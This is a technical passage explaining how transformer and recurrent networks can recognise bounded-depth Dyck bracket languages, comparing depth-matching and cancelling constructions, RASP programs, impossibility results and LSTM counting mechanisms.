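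Yao and colleagues do this without another attention head. The first feed-forward layer computes depth vectors for d_i − 1 and d_i + 1, then uses the openness bit to keep the first for an opening bracket and the second for a closing bracket. The selected vector replaces **d**_i in the query. At position 5 the network now searches for depth 2. The `{` scores 80 + 0.67 + 2 = 82.67, and every other token scores below 75.

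The head retrieves the partner regardless of its type, and the feed-forward layer then compares the two types. This order lets the network detect crossed pairs. In `( [ ) ]`, the depths are 1, 2, 1 and 0. The `)` at position 3 retrieves the latest opening bracket at depth 2, the `[`, and the types differ, so the network sets an error bit. A head that searched only for round brackets would find the `(` at position 1 and miss the error.

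A third layer gathers the error bits, including those for depths below 0 or above D, at the last position. For this layer, Yao and colleagues reuse the final layer of their other network, in which each bracket's position records whether the bracket has been matched. Under future masking, an opening bracket's position cannot attend to the later closing bracket that matches it, so the network must also check that the final depth is zero.

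Hayakawa and Sato give a softmax version of this search with separate score terms for depth, position and openness. The openness term makes every opening bracket attend to the start token, because only closing brackets need a partner. If two constants in the score are large enough, a closing bracket attends to the nearest opening bracket at the matching depth, or to the start token if there is none.

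### The same search as a RASP program

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) expresses almost the same method as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations all correspond to parts of a transformer. `select` applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions, which corresponds to an attention pattern, and `aggregate` averages values over the selected positions. Calculations at a single position correspond to feed-forward layers, and RASP puts no real restriction on them. The program can therefore turn an average into a count by multiplying it by the number of positions, a step that is hard to do in an actual network.

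The program labels every prefix of a string as balanced (T), legal but not yet balanced (P) or illegal (F). For `( ) ( ) )` the labels are P, T, P, T, F. The program first counts opening and closing brackets to get the depth, then adds 1 at each closing bracket. Both brackets in a pair have the same adjusted depth, so the adjustment serves the same purpose as the switch from d_i to d_(i−1).

The next step differs from the depth-matching head. A yes-or-no test can select all the earlier opening brackets at the same depth, but it cannot select the latest of them, and `aggregate` would average the whole group. Weiss and colleagues get round this by numbering the brackets at each adjusted depth from left to right:

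| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `(` | `)` | `[` | `{` | `}` | `]` |
| Adjusted depth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Number at that depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

At each adjusted depth, opening and closing brackets alternate, because a second pair cannot start there until the first has closed. A closing bracket's partner is therefore the bracket at the same adjusted depth with the number just before its own. The `]` has number 4 at depth 1, so its partner is number 3, the `[`. Only one bracket can match, so the head needs no tie-breaking.

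The program then retrieves the partner's token and checks whether the two brackets are in a list of allowed pairs. A prefix is illegal if it contains a mismatch or its depth is ever negative. Otherwise, it is balanced if it ends at depth zero and unfinished if it doesn't. The program has no depth limit, and adding bracket types requires more list entries but no extra layers or heads.

The program compiles to a transformer layout of four layers with at most two heads each. Weiss and colleagues also consider a theoretical operation, `select_best`, which keeps only the highest-scoring of the selected positions. With it, the program can take the last opening bracket at the right depth, as the depth-matching head does. This removes the numbering step, along with one layer and two heads. The resulting layout has three layers, the same number as the recognition network of Yao and colleagues.

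They trained transformers of that size on Dyck-2 strings of up to 100 tokens. The best reached 99.85 per cent accuracy, although its attention did not match the program. Networks with two layers averaged 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for those with three. The three-layer layout is therefore large enough for the task, but the small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a network needs all three layers.

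A program can also skip the openness test, because consecutive brackets at the same adjusted depth alternate between opening and closing. Yang and colleagues do so in a Dyck-k program for S-RASP, a later relative of RASP that can select the rightmost match directly. For each closing bracket, the program retrieves the nearest earlier bracket of any kind at the same adjusted depth and records an error if it is not an opening bracket of the same type.

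A RASP program is easier to follow than a list of weights, but it leaves out the numerical difficulties. In RASP, selected positions get exactly the right weight and unselected positions get none. Compiling a program gives the number of layers and heads, but not the weights, the vector size or the factor by which attention scores have to grow.

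## Can brackets be matched layer by layer without computing depth?

Brackets can be matched layer by layer without computing depth, at least for recognition. Yao and colleagues built a second network for Dyck-(k,D) that does this without counting anything. Each layer does one round of matching, like crossing out brackets with a pencil. The first round crosses out every pair with nothing between its two brackets, the second crosses out every pair with nothing left between them, and so on. A string of depth D needs at most D rounds, and one more layer checks the result, so the network has D + 1 layers. All of its heads use hard attention.

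### What each position stores

The vector at position i holds the same bracket type, openness bit o_i and position i/n as in the depth-matching network. In place of a depth vector, it has two further bits:

- the match bit m_i, which becomes 1 once the bracket has found its partner
- the error bit e_i, which becomes 1 if the bracket meets a partner of the wrong type

Only these two bits change, and both start at 0. The start token again counts as an opening bracket, and an end token as a closing one. Neither shares a type with any real bracket.

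### Finding the nearest unmatched bracket

Each of the first D layers has three heads. One copies the position's own vector. The left head sees only earlier positions and gives position j the score

j/n − m_j.

The right head sees only later positions and gives position j the score

1 − j/n − m_j.

Neither score depends on the query position, so only the masks make different positions attend to different brackets. On the left, unmatched tokens score 0 or more and matched ones score below 0, so the left head picks the latest unmatched token. The right head picks the earliest unmatched token on the right.

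In the running example `( ) [ { } ]`, count the start token as position 0 and the end token as position 7, with n = 7. The left head at position 6, the `]`, then computes these scores:

| j | Token | Score in layer 1 | Score in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | `(` | 0.14 | −0.86 |
| 2 | `)` | 0.29 | −0.71 |
| 3 | `[` | 0.43 | **0.43** |
| 4 | `{` | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| 5 | `}` | **0.71** | −0.29 |

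In layer 1, the head attends to the adjacent `}`. By layer 2, the curly brackets have cancelled out, so the same head attends to the `[`.

The two best scores can be as little as 1/n apart, so a softmax version would need length-dependent scaling, like the depth-matching head.

### Updating the match and error bits

An opening bracket needs a partner on its right, and a closing bracket needs one on its left. Let r and l be the positions that the right and left heads find. Let s_r be 1 if the token at r has the same type as the token at i, and define s_l in the same way. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the feed-forward layer computes

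m_i ← m_i ∨ (o_i ∧ ¬o_r ∧ s_r) ∨ (¬o_i ∧ o_l ∧ s_l)

e_i ← e_i ∨ ( ¬m_i ∧ [ (o_i ∧ ¬o_r ∧ ¬s_r) ∨ (¬o_i ∧ o_l ∧ ¬s_l) ] )

where the m_i on the right of each arrow is the value from the layer before. If an opening bracket finds a closing bracket of its own type, its match bit becomes 1. If the types differ, its error bit becomes 1. If it finds another opening bracket, nothing changes, because there is still something to cancel in between. Closing brackets follow the mirror image of this rule.

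The network needs the condition ¬m_i in the second line, which is missing from the formula Yao and colleagues print. Without this condition, the `{` at position 4 would keep searching after it had matched. In layer 2 it would find the `]`, which has a different type, and set an error bit in a valid string. Their diagram shows "matched" and "error" as separate states, so they probably intended the condition.

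The type comparison has to check that every bit agrees. (Here too the printed formula needs a correction: it joins the bits with "or", so it would treat the codes 01 and 11 as the same type.)

### Tracing a valid string and a crossed one

For the running example with D = 2, the match bits develop as follows:

| | `(` | `)` | `[` | `{` | `}` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
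| Depth (not used by the network) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Match bit after layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Match bit after layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Layer 1 cancels `( )` and `{ }`. It leaves `[` and `]` unchanged because the bracket to the right of `[` is `{` and the bracket to the left of `]` is `}`. Layer 2 then matches `[` with `]` and cancels them.

Layer 3 checks for errors and unmatched brackets. Its head gives position j the score e_j + 1 − m_j and retrieves the pair (e_j, m_j). Here every bracket has the pair (0, 1) and scores 0, so the head retrieves (0, 1) and the network accepts. A bracket with an error or without a partner would score at least 1, and the head would retrieve its pair instead. The start and end tokens have no partners among the brackets, so the head must exclude them, although Yao and colleagues do not say so.

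In `( [ ) ]`, the `[` and the `)` are neighbours of different types, so layer 1 sets the error bit at positions 2 and 3. The outer two brackets stay unmatched because each has a neighbour facing the same way. No brackets have cancelled, so the neighbours are the same in layer 2, which changes nothing. The final scores are 1, 2, 2 and 1. The head retrieves (1, 0) from position 2 or 3, and the network rejects the string.

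A mismatched pair also prevents the brackets around it from being matched. Yao and colleagues illustrate their network with `( [ ] ( ] )`. Layer 1 cancels the `[ ]` and sets error bits on the `( ]` that follows. The outermost round brackets would match each other, but they never become adjacent because the faulty pair stays between them.

The network therefore does not need the error bit. Two mismatched neighbours stay unmatched in every later layer, so the final layer would reject the string using the match bits alone. The error bit only adds a record of where the mismatch is.

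### Why D rounds are enough

The layer in which a pair cancels depends on how many levels of nesting are inside it, not on its depth. A pair with nothing inside cancels in layer 1, a pair with one level of nesting inside cancels in layer 2, and so on. In the running example, the `(` and the `[` are both at depth 1 but cancel in different layers.

If an opening bracket is at depth d, at most D − d further levels fit inside its pair. The pair therefore cancels by layer D − d + 1, which is never later than layer D.

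Conversely, a string that cancels completely must be correctly nested, because two brackets cancel only if they have the same type and everything between them has already cancelled. If the string cancels in D rounds, its depth is at most D. The network enforces this depth limit by having only D layers that cancel brackets. With D = 1 and the string `( ( ) )`, for example, layer 1 cancels the inner pair and layer 2 detects that the outer pair is still unmatched.

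The first D layers all have the same weights, so raising the limit by one just means inserting another copy of the same layer.

### The version for one bracket type and depth two

In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues work through Dyck-(1,2). Each position starts with the vector (o_i, 1, 0, 0, i/n), where o_i is now +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. The second entry is an active bit, the opposite of a match bit. It starts at 1 and drops to 0 when the bracket is matched. The next two entries start at 0 and store the values of the left and right neighbours. A missing neighbour counts as 0, so the network needs no start or end token.

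At each bracket, the first layer copies the values of the two adjacent brackets into the scratch space. The feed-forward layer then switches off the active bit of any bracket that is next to its match, and clears the scratch space. The second layer does the same with the nearest brackets that are still active. The string is valid if every active bit ends at 0. The paper's example is `(())(()())`, where the first layer cancels the three innermost pairs and leaves `()()` for the second.

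The printed score for the second layer, j/n − (a_j − 1), where a_j is the active bit, has a sign error and should be j/n + (a_j − 1). As printed, it adds 1 to the score of every cancelled bracket, so the head attends to those brackets over active ones. In `( ( ) )`, the head at the last bracket would attend to the cancelled `)` beside it instead of the `(` at position 1, and the network would reject a valid string.

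Yang and colleagues extend the network to k bracket types and depth D by letting o_i be any nonzero integer from −k to k and repeating the second layer's search until there have been D rounds. They don't need an error bit because mismatched brackets stay active.

In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) write the same network as a program in B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. The program needs no positional encoding. Its attention operations pick the leftmost or rightmost position that passes a test, so it can find the nearest earlier unmatched bracket directly by picking the rightmost one.

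They also trace a string that the program rejects, `())((()))(`, which has five opening and five closing brackets. After two rounds, positions 3, 4, 9 and 10 are left. The brackets at 3 and 10 have no partners. Those at 4 and 9 match each other, but two nested pairs lie between them, so matching them would take a third round.

### What the 2026 verification shows

*An Algebra of Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Kang, 2026) uses the Cookbook's Dyck-(1,2) network as one of three verification examples. The algebra describes a transformer as a process made of named actions, such as embedding the tokens or adding two vectors. Its operators combine actions in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives, and its axioms specify which expressions are equal.

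The network is written as seven equations, one for each stage in order. The process reads a string w, embeds it, applies two rounds of attention and feed-forward computation, outputs the final active bits, and returns to the beginning.

Wang and colleagues then replace every internal action with a "silent step" and remove the silent steps with the axioms. Two silent steps in parallel equal one, and a silent step that follows another action can go. By hand, they reduce the seven equations to a single one:

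network = read w, then output (a′_1, …, a′_n), then network

where a′_i is the final active bit at position i.

This equation shows that the stages connect in the right order and that the process returns to its starting state. It does not prove that the network recognizes Dyck-(1,2), which requires the active bits to all end at 0 exactly when the string is valid. Wang and colleagues state this condition when they describe the network, but they do not derive it from the axioms. They also leave checking that the bits are all 0 to something outside the network.

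Silent steps hide what each action computes, so the same derivation would work for a network that fetched the wrong brackets. The paper repeats the Cookbook's score with the wrong sign, next to a correct definition of the nearest active bracket, and the conflict does not affect the proof. Running the printed score on `( ( ) )` would reveal the error. Yang and colleagues' 2026 journal version of the Cookbook includes code for each construction and a suite of unit tests.

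### How cancelling compares with depth matching

| | Cancelling | Depth matching |
|---|---|---|
| Layers for recognition | D + 1 | 3 |
| Layers for next-token prediction | D | 2 |
| Masking | future and past | future only |
| Attention | hard in every layer | uniform, then hard |
| Layer normalization | not needed | needed to compute the depth vector |

For recognition with D = 2, both designs need three layers. With D = 10, cancelling needs eleven and depth matching still needs three.

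The cancelling construction would fail if its right head were simply removed. Suppose every position in `[ { } ]` could attend only to earlier positions. The `}` would find the `{` and set its own match bit, but the `{` could not attend to the `}`, so the match bit of the `{` would stay at 0. In layer 2, the `]` would then skip the `}`, attend to the `{` and signal an error.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that left-looking heads alone are enough for every language that their masked hard-attention networks can recognize, provided that the network gives its answer at the last position. But their proof uses a translation into temporal logic, and the resulting network need not cancel brackets in this way.

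The cancelling construction is less suited to next-token prediction. Yao and colleagues adapt it by adding a special token at the end of the prefix. As pairs cancel, the left head at this token attends further back until it reaches an open bracket, which is the stack top. After `( ) [ { }`, it attends to the `}` in layer 1 and the `[` in layer 2. But the stack top does not determine whether the stack is full, so the adapted network must also record the depth, which the recognizer did not have to do.

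The adapted network still uses both masks, so a new bracket can change the match bits of earlier brackets, and the network has to process the whole prefix again. A transformer with only future masking computes its predictions for all prefixes in a single pass, because its earlier vectors never change.

### What each design would leave inside a network

The two constructions differ most clearly in where a closing bracket attends. In the cancelling construction, the `]` of the running example attends to the `}` in layer 1 and to the `[` in layer 2. With more nesting inside the pair, its attention would take more layers to move outwards to the `[`. In the depth-matching recognizer, one sharp head attends directly from the `]` to the `[`, however many brackets lie in between.

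Depth matching also stores a depth value at every position from the first layer onwards, whereas cancelling stores match bits that switch on at different layers and do not determine the depth. For example, the `(` at position 1 and the `{` at position 4 have the same match bits at every layer, although their depths are 1 and 2. A probe for depth should therefore work well on a depth-matching network but have little information to use in a cancelling one.

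The two methods also set error bits at different positions. For `( [ ) ]`, the cancelling construction sets them at positions 2 and 3, while the depth-matching recognizer sets them at the two closing brackets, positions 3 and 4.

Ablation would also distinguish the two mechanisms. The matching layers of the cancelling construction are interchangeable, so a network that lost one of them would still handle strings up to depth D − 1. A depth-matching network that lost its first layer would no longer have the depths it uses to match brackets.

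Most of these signs of cancelling cannot appear in a model that uses only future masking. An opening bracket's vector cannot record whether the bracket has closed, because its partner comes later. Every closing bracket in a valid prefix has a partner, so its match bit would always be 1. A model can also have too few layers for cancelling to work. The models that Sharma and colleagues trained on Dyck-(20,10) have two layers, which could cancel only two of the ten levels of nesting that the language allows.

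## Why does bounding the depth help, and what do the constructions cost?

The cancelling construction needs another layer for each extra level of nesting. The depth-matching network has a fixed number of layers, but its numbers need more bits as strings get longer. Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019; journal version 2020) shows why some extra resources of this kind are necessary, proving one impossibility result for hard attention and another for soft attention. Limiting the nesting depth removes the obstacle for hard attention but not for soft attention.

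### Hard attention and the input-fixing argument

Hahn proved that no hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads can recognize Dyck-k, even for k = 1. The proof relies on a theorem that, for any such network and any sufficiently long input, one can fix an arbitrarily small fraction of the symbols so that the output depends on at most c of the others, where c does not grow with the input length. The theorem holds for any weights and any positional encoding, even with unlimited precision.

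The proof removes one layer at a time. In the first layer, the score that position i gives to position j depends only on the two positions and their symbols. The proof ranks the positions by the highest score each could reach and fixes the top one to the symbol that produces that score. The head at position i then never attends to any position lower in the ranking.

To do this for every head at every position, Hahn fixes a small random sample of symbols. For each head, the sample only needs to fix one of the top m candidates to its best symbol, and the chance that it fails to do so falls exponentially as m grows. The Lovász Local Lemma, a result from probability theory, then guarantees that some sample works for all the heads at once. Every first-layer vector now depends on a bounded number of symbols, so Hahn treats that layer as part of the input and repeats the argument for the next one.

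To apply this to Dyck-1, we make the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing brackets, then use the theorem to fix at most another tenth. The depth is n/5 at the start of the middle section, so these extra brackets cannot push it below zero, and the free brackets can still complete the string correctly. But the network's output depends on only c of the free brackets. Flipping any other free bracket in a valid string makes the string invalid without changing the output, so the network must be wrong about one of the two strings.

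The argument relies on strings whose depth grows with their length, but in Dyck-(k,D) any run of D + 1 opening brackets makes a string invalid. The theorem still applies to a network for Dyck-(1,2), but the fixed symbols may now include `( ( (`, in which case the network can reject the string without using any other symbol. Hahn gives the simpler example of recognizing strings that contain only ones, where a head only has to attend to a zero if there is one.

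This shows only that Hahn's proof does not carry over to bounded depth. The cancelling construction of Yao and colleagues shows that a hard-attention network can recognize Dyck languages of bounded depth.

### Soft attention and the shrinking influence of one symbol

A soft-attention head gives every visible position some weight, so fixing a few symbols cannot make it ignore the rest. Its weakness is that on long inputs, no single position can have much weight. If all scores lie between −A and A, the largest possible weight is

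e^(2A) / (e^(2A) + n − 1).

With A = 3, this bound is 29 per cent for 1,000 positions and 0.4 per cent for 100,000. Hahn carried it through all the layers to obtain the 1/n limit on one symbol's influence, mentioned earlier in connection with the depth-matching head. The limit holds for every symbol except the last and requires a bounded Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can magnify the difference between two inputs.

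After the prefix `( [ ] [ ] … [ ]`, the only legal closing bracket is `)`. If the first symbol were `[`, the only legal one would be `]`. On a long enough prefix, the network's final vector is almost the same in both cases, so it cannot be confident of the right answer in both. If the two prefixes are equally common, it can do no better than a 50:50 split between `)` and `]`.

Hahn measures the resulting error in cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. Prefixes with this problem make up a constant share of the distribution as n grows, so the cross-entropy on Dyck-2 stays a fixed amount above the best possible value.

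The prefix above never goes deeper than 2, so Dyck-(2,2) has the same problem despite its bounded depth. Layer normalization helps because it can magnify differences by a factor of order n when a vector's entries are of order 1/n. The depth-matching network uses layer normalization in its first layer, and its second layer uses either hard attention or softmax with scores multiplied by a factor that grows with n.

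With these tools, Yao and colleagues can also remove the depth limit. They replace D with n in the formula for the depth angle and give the network n and i/n³ as well as i/n. But the limit gives a wider margin. Dot products of unequal depths fall short of 1 by at least 1/(10D²) with the limit and 1/(10n²) without it. For D = 10 and n = 1,000, these minimum gaps are 1/1,000 and 1/10,000,000.

Hahn's soft-attention result also limits confidence, not accuracy. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer that recognizes parity (whether a bit string has an odd number of ones) with perfect accuracy, although flipping any one bit changes the answer. They then used layer normalization to bring its cross-entropy as close to zero as desired. Hahn did not prove a limit on accuracy because, he explained, such a proof for the related task of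 evaluating logical formulas would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory.

### Does position need log n bits?

Both networks of Yao and colleagues encode position i as i/n and need about log₂ n bits to give each of the n positions a different value. With 8 bits and 1,000 brackets, about four neighbouring positions share each value, so an attention head can't use the encoding to pick the latest of them.

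Yao and colleagues also stated a matching lower bound, under which no hard-attention network can recognize Dyck-(k,2) if its precision grows more slowly than log n. Their proof adapts Hahn's method but fixes only complete groups such as `( )` and `( [ ] )`. The fixed brackets therefore never make the string invalid, so the argument would apply even when depth is bounded.

The bound is false. Yang, Chiang and Angluin showed that hard-attention networks can recognize Dyck-(k,D) with a fixed number of bits, whatever the input length. They add that Binghui Peng, who co-wrote the original paper, told them in 2023 that the lemma behind the bound was false.

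A simple head is a counterexample to the lemma, which asserts that fixing a few symbols can make every vector depend only on the symbol at its own position. The head gives all earlier positions the same score and breaks ties in favour of the rightmost, so each position attends to the one immediately before it. Removing this dependence at every position would require fixing nearly the whole string.

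This head finds the previous position without any positional encoding. The mask hides later positions, and the tie-breaking rule picks the nearest remaining one. Both work at any length without storing a number, so the number of bits has to grow with length only if the network gets token order from a numerical encoding.

Softmax has no tie-breaking rule. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues imitate one by adding a bias such as 1/(j + 1) to the score at each position j. These biases get closer together at later positions, so longer inputs again need more bits of precision. The Cookbook allows precision and positional encodings to depend on length, but recommends that they be easy to compute. Without this restriction, a construction could store the answer to an undecidable problem in its positional encoding.

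### The star-free languages

Yang, Chiang and Angluin also showed that masked hard-attention networks with strict masks and no positional encoding recognize exactly the star-free languages. A star-free language can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, without the star for repetition. Dyck-(1,1) is star-free even though it is usually written `(ab)*`, because it can also be described as the set of strings that do not start with b, do not end with a, and do not contain aa or bb.

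The language `(aa)*`, which contains the strings of a's of even length, is regular but not star-free. Its automaton has to alternate between two states with each a, and star-free languages never require such a cycle.

Dyck-(k,D) has no such cycles either. Suppose a string repeats the same piece many times. If the piece raises the depth, D + 1 copies exceed the limit. If it lowers the depth, the string soon has a closing bracket with no open bracket to match. If it leaves the depth unchanged, as `) (` does, every copy after the first either restores the same stack or is illegal.

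The proof translates networks into linear temporal logic, in which a formula describes one position by what is true at others. The formula "φ since ψ" holds at position i if ψ is true at some earlier position and φ is true at every position in between. One head can evaluate this by attending to the latest earlier position where ψ is true or φ is false, and checking whether ψ is true there. Nesting one "since" inside another takes one more layer. The translation also works in reverse, from formulas to networks.

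More layers therefore always make it possible to recognize more languages. Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove this with a non-Dyck language, the strings of a's, b's and c's that have m + 1 a's in a row once the c's are deleted. m layers are not enough to recognize it.

But their theorem does imply that the number of layers in this model has to grow with D. On a fixed alphabet, only finitely many formulas of a given nesting depth differ in meaning, so networks with m layers can recognize only finitely many languages, however wide they are. Dyck-(1,1), Dyck-(1,2), Dyck-(1,3) and so on are all different, so no fixed number of layers is enough for all of them. The argument does not show how fast the number has to grow; the cancelling construction uses D + 1 layers. Depth matching avoids the growth because it counts with uniform attention, which the model excludes.

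The masks also have to be strict, meaning that a position cannot attend to itself, as it can in most real transformers. With non-strict masks and no positional encoding, a hard-attention network can recognize only languages in which doubling a symbol doesn't change whether a string is valid. Since `( )` is valid and `( ( )` is not, this rules out every Dyck-(k,D). Yang, Chiang and Angluin point out that soft attention similarly needs a start token to distinguish the positions in `( ( (`.

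### How a start token replaces positional encoding

Hayakawa and Sato obtain position from the start token in the same way as depth. The only change is that every bracket now has the value +1, whether it opens or closes. With a again as the start token's attention score, the output at position i is

( e^a/(e^a + i) , i/(e^a + i) ).

Normalization turns this into a unit vector at the angle

φ(i) = arctan( i/e^a ).

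The angle increases from left to right, so its sine can replace j/n as the recency term in a search. In `( ) [ { } ]`, the opening brackets at depth 1 are at positions 1 and 3. With e^a = 10, the sines of their angles are 0.100 and 0.287, so the search selects the later bracket.

For next-token prediction, the second layer computes the depth, and the third finds the stack top and retrieves the matching closing bracket. Recognition takes five layers. The first produces the positions, and the second and third compute d_i and d_i + 1. The fourth, as Hayakawa and Sato describe it, uses these values to find each closing bracket's partner. The fifth checks that no error was detected at an earlier position and that the final depth is zero. Some of the extra layers are needed because each layer has only one head, whereas Yao and colleagues run several heads in parallel.

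Encoding position in this design still requires more numerical precision as strings get longer. With e^a = 10, the sines of neighbouring positions near position 1,000 differ by about 0.0000001, whereas i/n separates neighbouring positions by 0.001 in a string of that length. The number of bits needed for the sines still grows logarithmically with string length, but about three times as fast as for i/n. The proofs assume exact real numbers, so they do not account for this requirement.

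The start token is not strictly necessary either. If a string's first two tokens differ, an extra block can produce a signal that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. Hayakawa and Sato use this to build a nine-layer recognizer that is right with probability at least 1 − 1/k.

### The costs compared

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, prove that two layers are enough for next-token prediction on Dyck-(k,D), but their network is much wider. They assume a first layer whose output depends only on each token's bracket type and depth. The second layer's attention can then follow any pattern that meets a balance condition, even a uniform one, because a six-layer feed-forward network with width of order k²D² decodes the output. For Dyck-(20,10), k²D² is 40,000, whereas a binary code for twenty bracket types takes 5 bits. They wanted to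 show how many attention patterns can solve the task, so they had no reason to keep the network small.

The table gives widths and precisions as orders of growth, without constant factors. Width means the size of each position's vector, except for Wen and colleagues, where it means the width of the feed-forward network.

| Construction | Language and task | Layers | Width | Precision | Source of position |
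|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, cancelling | Dyck-(k,D), recognition | D + 1 | log k | log n | i/n |
| Yao and colleagues, depth matching | Dyck-(k,D), next token | 2 | log k | log n | i/n |
| Yao and colleagues, depth matching without a limit | Dyck-k, next token | 2 | log k | log n | i/n, i/n³ and n |
| Yang, Chiang and Angluin | Dyck-(k,D), recognition | D + 1 | not stated | constant | strict masks and tie-breaking |
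| Wen and colleagues | Dyck-(k,D), next token | 2 | k²D² | not stated | none; first layer supplies depth |
| Hayakawa and Sato | Dyck-k, recognition | 5 | log k | exact real numbers | start token |
| Hayakawa and Sato | Dyck-k, next token | 3 | log k | exact real numbers | start token |

The standard for success differs among the next-token rows. Yao and colleagues use the threshold definition of generation, whereas Hayakawa and Sato require the network to approximate the true probabilities as closely as desired.

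A width of log k is possible because at most one closing bracket is legal at a time, and a binary code can identify it. In Shuffle-k, the bracket types nest independently, so any combination of closing brackets may be legal. Hayakawa and Sato prove that the width for next-token prediction must grow at least as fast as k/log k in this case. The log k widths do not depend on D, whereas a recurrent network's memory must grow with D.

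### From brackets to other grammars

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, June 2026) extended this kind of construction to grammars with many kinds of phrase and more varied branching. Every derivation tree in these grammars has the same fixed height. The network predicts the legal next words by working up the tree, combining words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. The number of layers grows linearly with the tree's height. The number of neurons grows linearly with the number of possible tree shapes and quadratically with the number of grammar rules.

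The attention weights in this network depend only on position, whereas a depth-matching head's weights depend on which brackets came earlier. A fixed attention pattern can group the right words for only one tree shape, so the number of shapes affects how many resources the network needs.

The result does not cover Dyck-(k,D), because its grammars have no recursion and generate only finitely many sentences. Even Dyck-(1,1) contains infinitely many strings, such as `( )`, `( ) ( )` and so on. Capping the length would make the language finite, but the construction might then need far more resources. If the tree follows the bracket pairs, strings of 20 pairs with a depth of at most 2 have 524,288 different shapes.

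### Existence and learnability

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. For example, Chiang and Cholak's network computes parity perfectly, yet Yang, Chiang and Angluin note that transformers do not learn parity in practice. Yao and colleagues warn that their network for unlimited depth may also be hard to learn.

Transformers learn Dyck-(k,D), but that is not evidence that they learn any of the constructions in the table. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce very different solutions to the same task, even with a tightly restricted architecture.

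The impossibility results apply only to sufficiently long inputs. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, there is a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length, although it needs more layers, more heads or larger weights as the maximum rises. A network could therefore get every string of up to 700 brackets right using a method that fails on strings of 7,000.

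## How do recurrent networks track the same brackets?

A transformer keeps a vector for every position it has read, and its attention heads can attend to any of them. A recurrent network has only one state vector of fixed size, which it updates at each token. That vector has to contain everything about the earlier brackets that will matter later. With one bracket type, the depth is enough, but with several types the vector has to encode the whole stack of unclosed brackets.

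### Counting with a single cell

The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network in which each unit has a cell value c_t and an output h_t:

c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t g_t

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f_t, input gate i_t and output gate o_t lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate g_t lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all four from the current token and the previous outputs. Despite its name, the forget gate keeps the old value when it is 1 and erases it when it is 0.

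Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who later designed RASP, showed in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) how to turn such a cell into a counter. If f_t and i_t are 1, and g_t is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, the cell value rises or falls by 1 at each token. These values are at the ends of their ranges, where the gates are saturated, so the network only needs large weights, not finely tuned ones.

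For the running example, the cell compares with the transformer's uniform head as follows:

| Position | Token | Cell value | tanh of cell value | Average d_i/i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | `)` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | `[` | 1 | 0.76 | 1/3 |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | 0.96 | 1/2 |
| 5 | `}` | 1 | 0.76 | 1/5 |
| 6 | `]` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cell has the same value at positions 1, 3 and 5, so there is no factor of 1/i to remove. However, the rest of the network receives this value only through tanh, which flattens large numbers. Depths 1 and 2 are easy to tell apart, but tanh(9) and tanh(10) differ by only about 0.00000003. The LSTM's outputs get harder to distinguish at greater depths, rather than at later positions as the averages do, so a limit on depth helps the LSTM directly. The network could also count in steps of 0.1, but then the gates or the candidate would no longer be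 saturated.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, looks similar but cannot count without limit. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1:

h_t = z_t h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) g_t

The two weights add up to 1, so the GRU can add something new only by shrinking its current state. With z_t = 1/2 and candidates of ±1, three opening brackets take the state from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. One closing bracket takes it to −0.06, although two brackets are still open. A simple RNN has a related problem, because it applies tanh to its whole state at every step. Both can learn to count over a limited range. A simple RNN that uses ReLU instead of tanh can count without limit, by adding up opening brackets in one unit and closing brackets in another, but it is hard to train.

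### Counters in trained networks

Weiss and colleagues trained a ten-unit LSTM and a ten-unit GRU to recognize strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. These are Dyck-1 strings in which all the opening brackets come before the closing ones. They plotted the LSTM's cell values and found a dimension that rose steadily through the a's and fell through the b's. The LSTM was accurate up to n = 256. The GRU had no clear counting dimension, and from n = 39 it accepted strings with one extra b.

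Those strings change direction only once. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) used Dyck-1 strings, whose depth can rise and fall any number of times. They trained three-unit networks to predict the legal next brackets on strings of 2 to 50 tokens, then tested them on strings of 52 to 100 tokens. A string counted as correct only if every prediction in it was right. Over ten runs, the median score on the longer strings was 100 per cent for the LSTM, 84 per cent for the GRU and 7 per cent for the simple RNN. An LSTM with a single unit also learned the task, and its cell value rose at each `(` and fell at each `)`.

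Suzgun and colleagues found the same behaviour on Shuffle-6, in which six bracket types nest independently. In an LSTM with eight units, six of the cells followed the depths of the six bracket types almost exactly. This is good evidence for the counting mechanism, because each cell's value can be compared directly with the depth it should track.

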